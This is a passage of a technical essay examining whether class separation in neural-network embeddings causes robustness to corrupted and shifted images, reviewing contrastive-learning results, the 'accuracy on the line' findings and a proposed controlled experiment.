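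*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims "bidirectional causality" from two tests that changed embeddings after training. Adding noise to the embeddings lowered accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between noise and accuracy. Compressing the embeddings to the directions that hold 95% of their variance lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points on average.

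Neither test supports the claim. Noise can move embeddings across a boundary whatever the shape of the clusters, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that geometry was the cause. The compression was supposed to improve the geometry, so accuracy should have risen if better geometry caused better accuracy. Both tests also alter the embeddings of a trained network, so they provide little evidence about a training loss that changes how the encoder responds to blur.

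### Supervised contrastive training on corrupted images

A more direct test is to train otherwise similar networks with and without a loss that rewards separation. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* compared its loss with cross-entropy on ImageNet-C. Corruption error is again relative to AlexNet's. Relative corruption error makes the same comparison after subtracting each network's clean error, so it measures the increase in error under corruption. The paper reports clean accuracy separately, and the table includes those figures on the assumption that they belong to the same networks.

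| Network and loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 77.6 | 68.6 | 96.2 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 78.7 | 67.2 | 94.6 |
| ResNet-200, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 52.4 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-200, supervised contrastive | 81.4 | 50.6 | 66.5 |

The contrastive loss lowered corruption error in both networks, but only by 1.4 and 1.8 points. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-200 with plain cross-entropy lowered it by 16.2 points.

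These gains are also no larger than the improvement on clean images would suggest, so there is no sign here that the contrastive loss provides protection beyond its benefit on clean images. Between the two cross-entropy networks, corruption error fell by about 4.9 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. At that rate, the contrastive networks' higher clean accuracy would predict reductions of about 5.4 and 2.5 points, and the actual reductions were smaller. This estimate is crude because the rate comes from only two networks, which also differ in depth and data augmentation.

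Contrastive training also differs from cross-entropy training in other ways, including using two altered copies of every image in each batch and training the head in a separate stage. Cross-entropy reached 77.5% accuracy on clean images when its batch was doubled to match, and 77.0% when it was trained for 1,400 epochs, so neither a larger batch nor longer training explains the gain on clean images. These checks didn't include corrupted images.

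*CoNe* (2023) reports a much larger effect from a loss that also uses each image's neighbours in the embedding. Its ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 52.7, about the same as the ResNet-200 in the table. However, its figures for cross-entropy and supervised contrastive training are identical to those above, so they probably come from the earlier paper. If so, differences in the training recipe could account for some or all of the reduction.

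Other comparisons suggest that contrastive training may help for reasons unrelated to compact classes. *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021) added a self-supervised contrastive loss to cross-entropy. Unlike the supervised version, this loss pushes apart images of the same class. Accuracy rose by 4.38 points on renditions of ImageNet objects and by 5.18 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs. No contrastive method was best on every measure of robustness.

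*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) likewise found that encoders trained without class labels generally lost less accuracy when images in a later task had distorted brightness or shuffled patches. A smaller loss can partly reflect a lower starting accuracy. Even so, both results suggest that stability under shift may instead come from learning to ignore image alterations, which reduces how far a corruption moves the embedding.

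### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did a more careful version of the rough ImageNet-C calculation in *Accuracy on the Line*. They evaluated more than 3,000 networks and simpler classifiers on ordinary and shifted test sets, then transformed each accuracy with the probit function (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ), which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, shifted accuracy was often close to a linear function of ordinary accuracy.

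| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |

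On CIFAR-10.2, changing the size of the network, the regularisation, the number of training images or the length of training moved networks along the line but not off it. A loss that merely raises ordinary accuracy would be expected to do the same. What matters for the present question is therefore effective robustness, a measure that *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses to test whether robustness methods work:

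effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy the line predicts from ordinary accuracy

That study found that ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new datasets well, and that most robustness methods did not protect against small changes between video frames. It also notes that a method can put a network above the line yet lower its ordinary accuracy so much that the network is no more accurate under shift than the ordinary one it is meant to replace.

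### How separation can help without beating the line

Miller and colleagues propose a theory that illustrates how separation might cause higher accuracy. Two classes are round Gaussian clouds, each with spread σ, and a linear boundary runs midway between them. If each class mean is s × σ from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(s), so its probit accuracy is s, the separation relative to spread.

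The shift multiplies the class means by α and the spread by γ, and moves the classes in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so the movement has little effect. The new separation is approximately

s′ = (α/γ) s

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the accuracy of a classifier with s = 2 drops from 97.7% to 91.9%, and that of a classifier with s = 2.5 drops from 99.4% to 96.0%. Greater separation causes higher accuracy under shift here, but ordinary accuracy already reflects all of that separation, so both classifiers lie on the same line. To rise above the line, a network would have to raise the ratio α/γ, so that the same shift shrinks its gaps less or widens its clusters less.

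In the model, separation on new clean images improves accuracy under shift, but an engineer who already knows the ordinary accuracy learns nothing more from it. Separation on the training images may not help, because it can increase without any improvement on new images.

### Where the line is a poor guide

Under some shifts, ordinary accuracy does not reliably predict shifted accuracy. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, networks with 95% ordinary accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. The relationship is also weak for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, so it is hard to judge how much of HYPO's large gain under that corruption exceeded what ordinary accuracy would predict. Miller and colleagues found a much stronger relationship when the noise had the same covariance as the images, with R² rising from 0.44 to 0.93.

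Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that networks with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse under shift. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift in such conditions. Spurious features can contribute to the reversal by adding to the irrelevant features.

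Pretraining can also change how accuracy under shift relates to ordinary test accuracy. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 after further training, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, another image collection, and questions the use of a single ordinary test set for both. Networks trained with a separation loss should therefore be compared with networks trained on the same data without it.

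Researchers can look for a linear trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift without labels from the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures agreement, which is how often two networks predict the same class. When accuracy follows a strong linear trend, agreement follows one with almost the same slope and intercept. When the accuracy trend is weak, the agreement trend is similarly weak. Researchers can therefore use agreement to detect when ordinary accuracy is a poor baseline for a particular shift.

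The trend between clean and corrupted accuracy is more regular on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so deviations from it are easier to interpret. In the nine-loss comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, two losses had equal clean accuracy, but the one that separated classes more was about two points more accurate on corrupted images. This is some evidence that separation affects corrupted accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts, but the losses also differ in other ways.

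### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary separation while keeping everything else as similar as possible. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train networks with the same design, images, augmentation and number of epochs, changing only the strength of one separation term. Repeat each setting with several random starting weights.
2. Train a second group without the term, varying the amount of data and the length of training, to establish the line for each shift.
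3. Train a control group with a penalty that ignores class, such as one on the length of the embeddings, to detect benefits of regularisation in general.
4. On held-out clean images, measure ordinary accuracy, the Fisher ratio and the embedding margins.
5. On paired corrupted images, measure accuracy and each embedding's movement towards the boundary as a share of its margin.
6. Repeat the accuracy tests on changes of style and of spurious features, where wider margins could help or hurt.

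If separation itself protects the classifier, then among networks with equal ordinary accuracy, those trained with a stronger term should be more accurate under shift, and a smaller share of images should move further than their margin. If separation only accompanies accuracy, the networks should stay on the line established by the second group. A gain that also appears in the control group would suggest that regularisation caused it.

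If margins widen but accuracy under blur doesn't change, the movement measurements could show whether blur also moved the embeddings farther or whether margins widened mainly for images that were already classified correctly under blur.

Detecting small effects would require training several networks per setting. If accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points among networks trained with the same settings, eight networks per setting give a standard error of 0.2 points for the difference between two settings. An effect of half a point would then be detectable. With only one network per setting, random variation could easily hide that effect or produce a difference where there is no effect.

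The temperature experiment by Kornblith and colleagues suggests that such a design is practical, because higher temperatures raised class separation while ImageNet accuracy stayed almost constant. A simple first step would be to test networks like these on ImageNet-C and measure margin and movement.
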